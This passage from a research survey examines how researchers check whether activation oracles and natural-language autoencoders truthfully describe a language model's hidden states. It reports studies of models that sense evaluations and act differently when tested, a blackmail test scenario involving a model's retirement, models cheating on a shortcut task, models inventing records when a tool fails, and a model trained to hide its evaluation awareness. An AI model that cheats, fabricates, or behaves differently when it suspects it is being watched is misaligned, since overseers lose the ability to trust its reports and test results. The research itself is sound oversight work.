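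Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95 percent. This saved 68 percent of the tokens on MMLU while keeping 97 percent of the original accuracy, and saved 33 percent on GPQA-Diamond with no loss of accuracy.

Backtracking is a somewhat better sign of real uncertainty. Boppana and colleagues separated out the DeepSeek-R1 responses to MMLU questions in which the probe stayed at least 90 percent confident throughout. Reconsiderations, sudden realizations and backtracks made up 2 percent of the reasoning steps in these responses, compared with 4.5 percent in the rest. They write in their abstract that such turns occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief, which seems too strong. The confident group made up 215 of the 522 responses, so if reasoning chains were equally long in both groups, it contained about 24 percent of all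 such turns.

A turn in the written reasoning also doesn't reliably mark the moment when the model changed its mind. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered twice as often in the ten steps after a shift in the probe's prediction as at other times, but this didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond. With GPT-OSS-120B, the turns tended to come before the shifts. The pattern also changed considerably with the length of the window.

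*Oops, Wait* (2026) classifies each "wait" by whether it comes before or after a jump in the probability of the answer. A "wait" before the jump usually introduces a new consideration, while after the jump the model is generally double-checking or summing up. Double-checking seems to be common. In the three models studied in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, about 87 percent of chains contained only one distinct answer, though the models proposed an answer about eight times on average. A verbalizer that reports serious doubt before every "Wait" would match the text well but often be wrong.

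### When the reasoning and the answer disagree

The model's reasoning and its answer sometimes support different descriptions of its state. Anthropic reports a case from the training of Claude Opus 4.6, which it calls "answer thrashing". While finding the area of a triangle, the model reached the equation −½S = −12, which gives S = 24, but kept writing 48. It repeatedly wrote that 48 was an accidental error, and at one point that a demon had possessed it. It then derived 24 again but gave 48 as its final answer.

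The training data contained a wrong label for this problem, so the model had received a higher reward for answering 48. An attribution graph traced the final 48 back to a "say 48" feature that was active while the model processed the problem. An activation oracle, applied to a token in the problem statement, produced text describing a classic geometry problem and stating that "the standard answer is 48".

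Researchers would mark the oracle wrong if they graded it against the model's derivation, but right if they used the final answer. The better account is that the model had memorized 48 and could also calculate 24 by a separate process. The oracle was describing a state from before the calculation began, so the calculation should not count against it. The conflict did show up in the written reasoning, but neither explanation given there, an accident or a demon, was the cause.

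The oracle's description is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the oracle may have memorized 48 too if it started as a copy of a version that had already trained on the faulty label. The attribution graph doesn't have this weakness, because it traces influences within the target model's computation. Anthropic did not observe this kind of distressed reasoning in ordinary pilot use.

### What the model has to write down

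METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* that written reasoning can still be used to check some things, even though models leave out causes and keep writing after they have settled on an answer. METR treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad for work a model can't do silently, so the text should be most informative about that work.

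METR tested this with maths problems that the models had failed on all ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers, which made lucky guesses unlikely. METR added a clue that revealed the answer, so a model that answered correctly had presumably used it. They wrote 131 clues, from plain statements to puzzles, and measured how well each model could decipher each clue without writing anything.

Some clues were too complex for the models to decipher without writing out their reasoning. In 21,272 chains of thought involving such clues, the researchers found at most three in which a model neither showed its main steps nor mentioned the clue. Chen and colleagues used a stricter standard, which required the model to acknowledge the hint, and by that standard the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues. But the looser standard is the relevant one for checking a description of the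 model's steps.

METR also asked another model, o3, to judge from the reasoning whether the models had used a clue. It caught 99.3 percent of the cases with a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8 percent of those without one. It did nearly as well on clues simple enough to need no written work, probably in part because an answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious without a derivation. A reader can therefore still tell from reasoning that omits a cause that the stated method did not produce the answer. METR had used an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, so these rates may not hold in ordinary use.

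The written reasoning is therefore a fair answer key for specific steps that the model can't do without writing them out. Suppose that, according to a verbalization, the model is about to subtract the people it counted twice. Researchers can first make the model answer without writing any reasoning. If it nearly always fails, but succeeds when it writes out its work, the subtraction probably has to appear in the text, and if it's missing, that is evidence against the verbalization. If the model succeeds without writing, a missing subtraction is only weak evidence.

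A mention of an influence, such as a professor's hint, is much stronger evidence than silence. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the hint did or didn't change the answer, and the model acknowledges the hint in 25 percent of cases where it changed the answer and 5 percent where it didn't. An acknowledgment raises the reader's confidence that the hint changed the answer from 50 to 83 percent, but silence lowers it only to 44 percent.

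Agreement between a verbalization and the reasoning is also weaker evidence when both could be the same plausible story. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that training rewards a chain of thought for leading to the right answer. Neither that goal nor an NLA's reconstruction goal requires an accurate account of how the model works. In an arithmetic problem, a verbalizer and a target model might both mention a possible sign error because sign errors are common. A match on an unusual detail, such as whether the ice cubes fried for three minutes or four, is harder to explain this way, provided the detail isn't in the nearby text.

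Which steps a model has to write down also depends on the model. METR tested Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B, and newer models can do more without written reasoning. A newer model may not need to write anything to decipher a clue that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could decipher only in writing, so researchers have to repeat the forced-answer check for each target model before they use its reasoning as an answer key.

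## How can a state be checked when the model neither mentions it nor visibly acts on it?

Auditors need verbalizers most when a model's words and actions don't reveal its state, which is also when later behavior is least useful for confirming a verbalization. Researchers have partly worked around this by changing the circumstances that should produce the state, or by choosing tasks where the transcript or an outside record lets them check part of the verbalization. These tests suggest that verbalizations reflect unexpressed states, but they don't show how often, or whether the information functions as a belief in the model.

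The main case is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites figures from the AI Security Institute on two Claude models. When the institute asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned a test without prompting in 2.3 percent of cases, compared with 11.0 percent for Opus 4.5. Someone reading only the transcripts would have concluded that Opus 4.6 was less aware.

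Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared internal and written signs of evaluation awareness in six open models. They derived a direction in each model's activations from 16 pairs of prompts that differ in whether the model is talking to a real user or an AI evaluator. At the best layer, this direction separated real chats from honesty-test questions with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. But a judge found no written sign of awareness in at least 93.9 percent of each model's responses to the honesty test. The prompt-level rank correlation between the two measures stayed below 0.19.

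The correlation could not have been high, because written signs were rare. If a judge flags a share p of responses, the rank correlation between its flags and a continuous score can't exceed √(3p(1 − p)). That limit is 0.41 for the model with the most flags (6.1 percent of responses) and 0.07 for the one with the fewest (five of 3,000 responses). The models mention the state too rarely for their text to be used to check the score, whatever their activations contain.

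### Looking for suspicion in 50 tokens

One of Anthropic's safety tests examines whether a model will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after learning that he is going to retire it and that he is having an affair. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 declined, and its reasoning never mentioned a test. But the verbalizations of its internal states included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The refusal doesn't show whether that phrase is accurate, because a model that believed the scenario was real and objected to blackmail would also refuse.

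Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed a way to measure such signs across many transcripts. They pick 50 tokens at random from the model's responses, excluding tool calls, and verbalize the activation at each one. The same grader that agreed with hand grading 97 percent of the time then checks the verbalizations for signs of evaluation awareness. If it flags at least one of the 50, they count the transcript as showing evaluation awareness.

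The hard part was getting the grader to separate references to a test from descriptions of the material. "Hausa/Yoruba MMLU-style question conventions" counts as awareness, but "Deliberate pedagogical Nigerian exam answer in progress" does not. Some verbalizations name the benchmark, including SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks. It is debatable whether naming a benchmark's format amounts to suspecting a test, since a student's homework can look like an MMLU question, and a model could recognize the style while treating the request as ordinary. The measure therefore detects mentions of testing, which may not always reflect a belief that a test is under way.

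### Changing what the model should suspect

If the measure tracks the model's suspicion, it should be higher on tests than in real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied it to seven alignment evaluations and nine capability benchmarks. They compared the results with those from Anthropic's internal coding sessions, ordinary user traffic, and conversations flagged for harmful content or attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. The flagged conversations are the hardest comparison because they can look like safety tests.

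The measure exceeded 5 percent on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. It also flagged 2 of 50 coding sessions, both about designing evaluations, so it seems that discussing evaluations can be enough to trigger a flag. The researchers treat this 4 percent rate as an approximate noise floor, but the 95 percent confidence interval for 2 out of 50 runs from about 0.5 to 14 percent. An evaluation that barely exceeds 5 percent may therefore not be flagged more often than real coding work.

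A bigger problem is that tests and real conversations contain different text. A verbalizer that recovers a multiple-choice chemistry question from an activation could recognize the benchmark even if the target model hasn't, just as it could work out that a user is Irish when the target model hasn't. A capable reader with only the transcripts would probably also flag evaluations as tests more often than real conversations.

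The researchers then had Claude rewrite the user prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. One GPQA question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The measure was equal or lower on all eleven rewritten evaluations, though several of the differences were within the noise. This comparison keeps the task the same but changes the wording, so a verbalizer that judges the recovered text could produce the same result.

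Steering changes the model's activations without changing the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues subtracted the model's activations on a matched control prompt from its activations on a prompt stating that it is being tested. They added the resulting vector at every layer and sampled new responses. On all six evaluations, steering towards awareness of being tested raised the measure and steering away lowered it. This held even on MMLU and GPQA, where the model never mentioned a test.

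The increase is weaker evidence than the decrease. Adding a testing vector to the activations that the NLA reads is close to planting the state, so a working verbalizer should mention it. The decrease is harder to explain as text inversion, because the benchmark question stays in the prompt when the researchers subtract the vector. The NLA's ordinary mentions of testing therefore seem to depend on something that the activations share with an explicit statement about testing. That shared element could still be the topic of testing rather than a belief that a test is happening.

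Older transcripts from the Opus 4.6 audit add a little support. They cover nine alignment evaluations with increasingly strong steering away from awareness. On six of them, the measure was already close to zero, so it could hardly fall. On the other three, the measure and the model's mentions of a test both fell steadily as the steering got stronger.

### What a score of 40 percent could mean

These experiments show that the measure moves in the expected direction when circumstances change. They don't show that it is calibrated, meaning that a score of 40 percent corresponds to a 40 percent rate or degree of suspicion. The rule of counting any flagged token makes the score depend heavily on how many tokens the researchers sample. If the grader flags a share s of a transcript's verbalizations, and the flags are independent, the chance that the transcript counts as aware is:

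1 − (1 − s)⁵⁰

This gives about 5 percent when s is 0.1 percent, 40 percent when s is 1 percent, and 92 percent when s is 5 percent. A score of 40 percent could mean that the model clearly suspects a test in 40 percent of transcripts, or that it suspects one in every transcript but the NLA mentions it at only one token in a hundred. With 10 tokens per transcript, the second case would give a score of about 10 percent.

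Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their rule arbitrary and recommend using the scores only to compare evaluations or conditions. Even these comparisons can mislead when answers differ in length. Suppose a more realistic prompt leads to a longer answer, and the signs of suspicion appear only in the answer's opening sentences. Fewer of the 50 tokens will come from those sentences, so the score will fall even if the model's suspicion hasn't changed.

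On the blackmail test, the measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test. This was the only evaluation where open mentions exceeded 5 percent. The responses run to thousands of tokens, and the mention occupies only a small part. If it takes up 40 tokens out of 4,000, a random sample of 50 tokens has about a 40 percent chance of including at least one of those 40.

Sampling doesn't fully explain the low score, because verbalizations of tokens right next to the mention didn't express awareness either. The model was raising the possibility of a test in its output at that point, so the NLA very probably left something out. An auditor therefore can't treat verbalizations that never mention a test as good evidence that the model took the situation to be real.

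### Whether the suspicion changes anything

Anthropic's more recent audits require more than a mention of testing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it for evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher requires internal readouts that connect the awareness to a concrete choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

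Such a score implies that the awareness influenced the choice. In the CHIVE test, NLAs almost never stated such connections, and a judge who reads about both the awareness and the choice can easily assume a connection that the NLA didn't state. The main objection from cheema is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of evaluation awareness's effect on what Mythos 5.2 does.

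Researchers can estimate whether such a state is present by changing what they tell the model and seeing whether its behavior changes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment using a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding one line to tell the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 percent of runs. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose cheating fell from 57 to 53 percent. These results are tentative and come from one environment, but they suggest that behavior can help check for test awareness in some models and not in others.

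Suppose the model believes it is in a test exactly when the line is present, and a reader thinks the line is equally likely to be present or absent. If Fable 5.2 cheats, the reader's confidence that it believes it is in a test should fall from 50 to 17 percent. If it doesn't cheat, the confidence should rise only to 58 percent. With Fable 5.1, the confidence stays between 48 and 52 percent whether or not it cheats, so its behavior would be almost no evidence for or against a verbalization that mentions a test.

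### Invented records

Sometimes the transcript proves part of a verbalization true. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing test Qwen3-8B on 62 clerical tasks, such as looking up an identifier, finding a citation or checking a status. The tasks are impossible because a necessary tool is broken. They keep only the episodes where the model, over 24 samples, reliably invents the missing information without saying so.

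They average the activations in a window around the second-to-last token of the invented value and sample 48 verbalizations of the average. Claude Opus 4.8 rates from 0 to 10 how clearly each verbalization indicates that the information is fabricated, for example with the phrase "mock license records". A rating of 7 or more counts as a detection. About 1 percent of verbalizations from transcripts without fabrication reach that rating.

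The transcript shows that the model had no source for the value and invented it, but not that the model knew the value was false. The model may have registered that the lookup failed and written a value anyway. Or it may have continued the text with something plausible, as in an ordinary hallucination, without representing the value as untrue. Both would produce the same words. The 24 samples don't distinguish between these possibilities either, because a model can hallucinate consistently.

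A phrase such as "mock license records" may support the first explanation less than it seems to, because invented values often look like sample data. A license number ending in 12345 resembles the examples in software manuals, and a verbalizer might output "mock" for that reason alone. The low false-positive rate rules this out only if the values in the honest transcripts look just as artificial.

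A stricter control would have a working tool return exactly the value that the model had invented, so that the model would be copying a real tool result. If the verbalizations still described mock data, they would be responding to how the value looks. If those descriptions disappeared, the NLA would be responding to where the value came from. The second result would be better evidence of knowledge, though a model can represent that a tool returned nothing without representing its own statement as false.

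A false-positive rate of 1 percent is also less reassuring when an auditor checks many transcripts. Suppose the model invents one value in 200, and a single verbalization detects 30 percent of the invented ones. About 87 percent of detections would then be false alarms. Flagging a transcript when any of 50 verbalizations indicates fabrication would raise the false-positive rate to about 40 percent if the errors were independent. Bazzani and Mossing instead report the share of verbalizations that indicate fabrication. Even so, results vary so much between NLAs trained with different random seeds that they don't use this test to compare training methods.

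One verbalization could cover more of a transcript when the state was spread across many tokens. Mentions of fabrication were about equally likely anywhere in the invented passage, so averaging over more tokens made detection more likely until the window extended beyond the passage. In the Taboo test, mentions of the secret word were concentrated at the start of the assistant's turn, and wider windows diluted them. An auditor could therefore search a long transcript for fabrication in fairly wide windows, but might miss a state that appears at only a few tokens.

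### Facts in outside records

When a state concerns a fact about the text, researchers can check a description of it against outside records instead of the model's behavior. Bazzani and Mossing do this to test for latent knowledge, meaning information in a model's activations that the model can't or won't state when asked. One of their three tests is the native-language test described earlier. The other two concern the age group of a blog's author and the period of a prose passage written between 1700 and 1920. All three attributes could help a model predict the next word, but a chat assistant has probably had little training in reporting them.

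The tests use 901 blog posts, 996 prose passages and 849 essays, none of which states or directly implies the answer. The NLA verbalizes activations from four to eight random places in each document. Claude Opus 4.8 reads the verbalizations without the document and judges which age group, period or language they indicate.

To check that the knowledge was latent, the researchers also asked Qwen3-8B itself, using 32 wordings of each question and giving it either the document or the verbalizations. With almost every wording, it was more accurate when it read the verbalizations, even though these describe its own activations from reading the same document. Qwen3-8B might detect signs of a Japanese writer while predicting the next word but fail to use them when it answers a direct question.

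Some of the advantage may come from the verbalizer's training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the warm-start descriptions after reading the source texts, and the verbalizer may have learned from those descriptions to infer an author's background. Qwen3-8B also received eight verbalizations for each place in the document, or 32 to 64 in all, so it could rely on whatever they mentioned most often. A fairer comparison would use the stricter control described earlier, which in this case would be a copy of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on the same Sonnet descriptions with the text as input instead of activations.

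Outside records also describe the author rather than the model's state. If Qwen3-8B represents a Korean student's essay as a Japanese student's, an accurate verbalization of that state will mention Japanese, but the test will count it as wrong.

Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so it is the better choice for identifying where a writer comes from. The verbalizations are instead useful for finding out what Qwen3-8B had detected.

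The strong result for Opus 4.8 also means these tests won't work for every target model. If the target can readily report the attribute, a correct verbalization reveals nothing hidden. For such models, Bazzani and Mossing suggest choosing new attributes that help predict text but are hard for the model to state. Attributes that meet both conditions and have reliable records will probably become harder to find as models improve.

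Longer training doesn't reliably improve scores on latent knowledge. Scores on the historical period rose early in training and then declined, even as reconstruction improved. Scores on the blog author's age stayed flat after the first 100 steps, and better NLA recipes didn't raise them. Even Opus 4.8 was much worse at inferring age than the other two attributes, so Bazzani and Mossing suggest that Qwen3-8B's activations may contain little information about age.

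### A model trained to leave a sign

Another approach is to train a model to hide its evaluation awareness but leave a sign that researchers can read. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (November 2026) does this with Qwen3.5-27B. The researchers fine-tuned it on invented documents about a family of models that write § in their answers whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. Further training removed most discussion of tests and of the symbol from the model's reasoning. Researchers can then use the symbol to label each response and check whether a tool predicts that label from earlier activations.

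Activation oracles predicted the symbol poorly. Their best median AUROC across four sets of prompts was 0.632, compared with 0.580 for the same model without the oracle training when the researchers selected its best result in the same way. The other interpretability tools the researchers tried didn't recover the label reliably either.

The symbol is an incomplete label for evaluation awareness. It appeared in 99.7 percent of responses to MMLU questions but in 5.0 percent of responses to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, so it mainly tracks exam-like questions. On AgentHarm, which tests whether models with tools will carry out harmful tasks, it appeared in 6.3 percent of responses even when the system prompt stated that the model was under evaluation. If an oracle reported evaluation awareness in the remaining cases, the missing symbol would count against it, even though the model had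 just read that it was in a test.

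## When does the behavioral check give the wrong verdict?

A behavioral check can be wrong in two ways. In a false pass, the verbalization matches what the model does, but the verbalizer didn't produce it by reading the model's state. In a false failure, the verbalization describes the state correctly, but the model then does something else. False passes are the more serious problem for auditors. Researchers who have looked for them in activation oracles have often found that the oracles seemed to be relying on the prompt's words or their own knowledge. Many false failures are easier to avoid because they come from a poor choice of token, layer or behavior.

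### Answering from recovered text

Text inversion is the best-documented route to a false pass. Suppose a user writes, "My flight leaves Lisbon at 6:15 and I haven't packed. Should I go to bed or stay up?" A researcher saves activations from the end of the message and asks an oracle what the model will recommend. The oracle could get the answer like this:

1. The activations carry traces of the words that the model has just read, because the model needs them to continue the text.
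2. The oracle has trained on about 600,000 examples of predicting nearby words, so it can recover something like "flight 6:15, not packed, bed or stay up".
3. The oracle is itself a language model, so it can answer the user's question from those words. It favors staying up.
4. The target model also recommends staying up. The oracle started as a copy of it, so the two tend to give the same advice.
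5. The judge records a correct prediction.

The activations may not have contained any decision when the researcher saved them, and the oracle would have passed anyway.

Li and colleagues built this shortcut from two separate models. They trained an inverter on 8.8 million text passages to rebuild a text from its activations. They then gave an ordinary language model the rebuilt text and a question, such as which currency a country uses, but no activations. It answered correctly 64 percent of the time, averaged over six kinds of question. A verbalizer trained with the method of Pan and colleagues, reading activations from the same layer, averaged 61 percent. The verbalizer could therefore have reached its score by rebuilding the text internally, though this result doesn't prove that it did.

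NLAs take the same shortcut to some extent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that verbalizations sometimes quote sentences from the context word for word. An NLA can't copy a whole context, because its verbalizations are shorter than 500 tokens and the contexts used in training are longer. But one quoted sentence may be enough to predict what the model will do, so this limit gives little protection in a behavioral test.

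### Same words, different earlier text

Jakkli and colleagues tested for this with their complete and incomplete problems. They obtained 54 neutral phrases, such as "No, because it's a", from 25 pairs of problems. For each phrase, they used the oracle to classify whether the problem lacked information, once with activations from the complete version and once from the incomplete one. The oracle gave the same classification for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases, and it never identified the missing fact.

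The oracle also reported missing information for 59 percent of the complete problems. Since its answers almost never differed between the two versions of a problem, it must have reported missing information for about 60 percent of the incomplete problems too. A researcher who tested only incomplete problems would have found it right more often than not.

The oracle may be right to give the same answer for both versions of the problem. Bauer and colleagues, who adapted this task for AObench, describe it as using questions where the model lacks a key fact but doesn't detect the gap. If the target model didn't detect that the pool's length and width were missing, its activations need not differ in that respect, and the same answer would be accurate for both versions. Researchers should therefore first confirm that the model handles the two versions differently, for instance by reading what it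 writes later. The target model's failure to detect missing facts would not explain the oracle's false alarms on complete problems.

In another control, Jakkli and colleagues started with cases where the oracle had correctly explained why Qwen3-32B was about to backtrack. They then put a different mistake earlier in the chain of thought, without changing the tokens the oracle received. In one case, the model was verifying that 17 × 23 = 391 with the identity (a − b)(a + b) = a² − b², and in the edited version it checked the last digit instead. The oracle received only the activations for ". Wait," and its explanation correctly changed from algebraic identities to digit checking. But the words "units digit" came immediately before those tokens. Across 15 edited chains of thought in maths, logic and physics, every correct update repeated a keyword from just before the tokens the oracle received.

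The oracle must have used the activations for these updates, since the tokens were the same, but it may have picked up only the last few words before those tokens. An accurate oracle would often repeat nearby words too, because the reason for backtracking tends to be close to where the model backtracks. A sharper test would put a misleading keyword next to that point and the real mistake several sentences earlier. Such edits are hard to make, and many that Jakkli and colleagues tried either stopped the model from backtracking or made it backtrack for an unrelated reason.

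Newer oracles do better on controls of this kind. One AObench task, "Not Just Reading Tokens", gives the oracle the same tokens from different earlier contexts and checks whether its answers differ meaningfully. Bauer and colleagues report that their training changes significantly improved results on this task. This is encouraging, but an oracle could also improve by recovering more of the earlier text.

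Researchers can rule out text recovery by keeping the whole text constant and changing the model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) does this with three Taboo models, which are copies of one base model, each fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. All three received the same message, but the verbalizer, which was trained only on the base model, gave a different answer for each, and text recovery can't explain that difference.

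Jakkli and colleagues found something similar when they steered a model towards talking like a pirate. At a low steering strength, the output looked almost normal, and a language model reading it detected no change, but the oracle did.

Verbalizers can therefore read more than the text, at least when researchers have planted the state. Researchers can't run the same control on a natural state, because a model has essentially the same activations each time it reads a given text. To vary the state, they would have to change the text or intervene on the model.

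### Answering from the verbalizer's own knowledge

An oracle can also be right without using the activations. The control is to ask it the same question without them.

Jakkli and colleagues ran this control on topics that the Chinese government censors. Qwen3-32B has information about these topics but often refuses to discuss them or gives false answers. The researchers used three prompts, about the persecution of Falun Gong, the 1989 events at Tiananmen Square and the detention camps in Xinjiang, and asked the oracle whether the model was hiding information. With the model's activations, the oracle always distinguished these topics from harmless ones. Without them, it disclosed censored facts more readily and sometimes did better on the first two topics. An ordinary copy of Qwen that read the transcript did about as well as the oracle on most prompts and gave more detail on two of them.

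The oracle is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3, so it had learned the same facts, and the fine-tuning seems to have weakened the training that makes Qwen3 withhold them. Three prompts are few, but they show how a behavioral check could give the wrong verdict. The oracle reports that the model is hiding facts about Tiananmen, and the model's evasive answer matches that report. But the oracle might well have reported the same thing about a model that had never learned those facts.

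Li and colleagues separated the two models' knowledge more carefully. They invented people with attributes such as a country of origin and a favorite drink, then trained a target model on biographies of them. In one dataset, the attributes matched what each person's name suggested, and a verbalizer with no knowledge of these people named the right country 72 percent of the time. In another, the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people before training the target model, and the verbalizer's accuracy on countries fell to 3 percent. Its answers about the shuffled model matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones, so it was probably guessing from the names.

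In the reverse experiment, they trained a verbalizer on fantasy characters with made-up attributes and gave it activations from a target model that had learned nothing about them. A faithful verbalizer would have scored zero, but this one was right 12 to 45 percent of the time, depending on the attribute. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values. But even the guesses must have come from the verbalizer, because the target model had never learned those values.

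It is hard to tell from an ordinary behavioral test whether a verbalizer is reading the target model's activations or answering from its own knowledge, because a verbalizer that started as a copy of the target has mostly the same knowledge. Li and colleagues suggest testing with inputs to which the two models give different answers. If the verbalizer normally answers "Sydney" but says "Melbourne" when it reads activations from a target model that is about to say "Melbourne", its own knowledge is unlikely to explain the answer.

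A question can also prompt an oracle to invent an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings of the question raised or lowered their oracles' scores by about 10 percentage points. One oracle made up an explanation about memorable brand names when they asked it about a model's answer to a request to bypass electronic locks.

### When a correct description fails

The model may switch answers between the verbalized token and its final response. Suppose a user asks which Paris museum to visit on a Monday, and a verbalization from the end of the question mentions the Musée d'Orsay. Partway through the model's reasoning, the fact that the Orsay is closed on Mondays comes up, and the model recommends the Louvre. A judge who sees only the recommendation will mark the verbalization wrong, although it may have correctly described the answer the model favored at that token.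 Researchers can find such cases by forcing an answer at the verbalized token and again after each reasoning step. If the forced answer changes from the Orsay to the Louvre, the early verbalization shouldn't count as an error.

In other cases, the state is present but doesn't affect the behavior researchers chose to measure. For example, a user might mention a peanut allergy and then ask for a tomato soup recipe. The verbalization mentions the allergy, but deleting the user's remark doesn't change the recipe, because tomato soup has no peanuts anyway. This result counts against the claim that the allergy influenced the recipe, but not against the claim that the model had registered the allergy.

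A request for satay sauce would be a better test. An activation saved before the request begins is the same in both conversations, because the model processes text from left to right, so the researcher can compare one verbalization with both replies. A satay recipe without peanuts would show that the model had registered the allergy, but not that this activation contained the information, since the model could also have used the activations for the remark itself.

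Random sampling also causes false failures, as with the model that answers "Sydney" on 70 percent of runs. If the check used 25 runs, "Sydney" would be the majority answer about 98 percent of the time.

Resampling doesn't help if the behavior depends on the setup. In the toy case where a reward formula led Claude Opus 4.6 to give even numbers, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that small changes to the prompt and even tiny numerical differences in the model's computation affected the result. They apparently could not replicate the behavior through Anthropic's public interface. A researcher who saves activations in one setup and records behavior in another may blame the verbalizer for a mismatch caused by the difference in setup.

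Forcing the model to answer can make the check reject an accurate verbalization. Suppose a tenant asks whether a landlord may keep a deposit, and according to the verbalization, the answer depends on the state where the tenant lives. The researcher interrupts the model and allows only "yes" or "no". The model answers "no", so the judge marks the verbalization wrong, even though the model would have written "it depends" if allowed to finish. Researchers can try several wordings of the interruption, allow an undecided answer, and compare the result with the model's uninterrupted answer.

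Finally, the activation may come from the wrong token. A model has to translate "The bat flew out of the attic" into French. At the token "bat", it has not yet read "flew", so a verbalization that mentions baseball may be accurate even though the model later writes "chauve-souris", the French word for the animal.

One case from the CHIVE test may be a real example. A user asked Gemma-3-27B for a script introduction to the headline "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected", and Gemma wrote about the actor's secret donations to charity. When Karvonen, Ong and colleagues replaced "Crew" with "Fans", the charity theme disappeared. The verbalization at "Crew" described only a 1960s television show, and the predictor wrongly predicted that the word wouldn't matter. But Gemma may have formed the charitable interpretation only after processing the rest of the headline. In that case,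 the verbalization left nothing out.

The choice of layer can matter as much as the choice of token. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested an oracle for Qwen3.6-27B on the Taboo task in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*. The oracle named the secret word in 41 percent of cases with activations from three-quarters of the way through the network, and in 6 percent with activations from halfway. For Gemma-2-9B, the best of the three depths they tried was a quarter of the way through.

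A verbalizer sometimes works better on a layer other than the one it was trained on. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that an NLA trained on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B named the secret words of six Taboo models more reliably when it read an earlier layer. Researchers should therefore try several layers, but choose among them using examples separate from those used for the final score, because otherwise the best score will partly reflect luck.

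### How far to trust a single claim

A behavioral check grades the verbalization as a whole, so a text full of false statements can still lead to a correct prediction. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested both the predictions and the statements for four NLAs that Anthropic had released. One judge saw only the verbalization and predicted whether the target model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification. Its F1 scores, averaged over the three outcomes, ranged from 65 to 84 percent. A second judge compared the verbalizations with the source text and found that 76 to 93 percent of their claims were unsupported or contradicted.

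In one example, the source text gave "Jonn Hart" as a stage name and Di'Jonn Grizzell as the person's real name. An NLA for a Qwen model correctly indicated that the text was about someone's actual name, but it supplied three different names, all wrong.

The share of unsupported claims overstates how often NLAs are wrong about the model. A claim counts as unsupported if the source text neither states nor implies it. A correct forecast of the next sentence or a true statement about the model's reasoning could therefore count as unsupported.

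Lek and colleagues also tested whether the useful part of a verbalization was more than its general topic. They replaced each verbalization with one from a closely related text that had a different answer. For the question of who lent the book, for example, the two texts might be "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". Before reinforcement learning, the probability that the judge gave to the correct answer was typically about two to three times higher with the right verbalization than with the replacement. Within a few hundred training updates, it was three to eleven times higher. The verbalizations had become more specific to their texts, but unsupported claims had also become more common in the three NLAs that the researchers trained themselves. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, by contrast, had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant while they trained their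 Claude NLAs.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' rule of trusting themes more than details may hold because the activations often lack the details. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed 1,517 specific claims in the verbalizations of a released Qwen NLA, one at a time, and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. Only about 2 percent of the changes made it noticeably worse. The true share is probably higher, because the method is not very sensitive. A related control detected a topic known to be in the activations only 28 percent of the time. But probes trained on the activations were also about a third as accurate on specific facts as on the general topic. If an activation contains only the topic and the NLA writes several fluent paragraphs about it, the names and quotations must come from somewhere other than the activation.

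Fraser-Taliente and colleagues based their other rule, that repeated claims are more reliable, on the last ten tokens of each text. They counted how many of the earlier verbalizations contained each claim from the final token's verbalization. But ten repetitions are much weaker evidence than ten independent reports, because neighbouring activations carry much of the same information and the same verbalizer describes them all. Mistakes that come from the verbalizer's own associations can also recur. In the Twitch case described earlier, verbalizations frequently mentioned famous streamers, which led the predictor to the wrong cause.

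Training can reduce the number of false claims, but after the short factuality phase described earlier, the NLAs in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* were less likely to mention concepts that the researchers had injected by steering.

### Can an oracle tell when it is right?

Auditors could discard doubtful answers if oracles gave a reliable measure of confidence. Torrielli and colleagues compared five such measures on four oracles for Qwen and Gemma models, with 6,000 samples for each measure and oracle. They used the Taboo task with 20 secret words, which rules out the false passes described above because the secret word never appears in the text and text inversion can't recover it. An oracle without activations would receive the same input for every word, so it could be right at most one time in 20.

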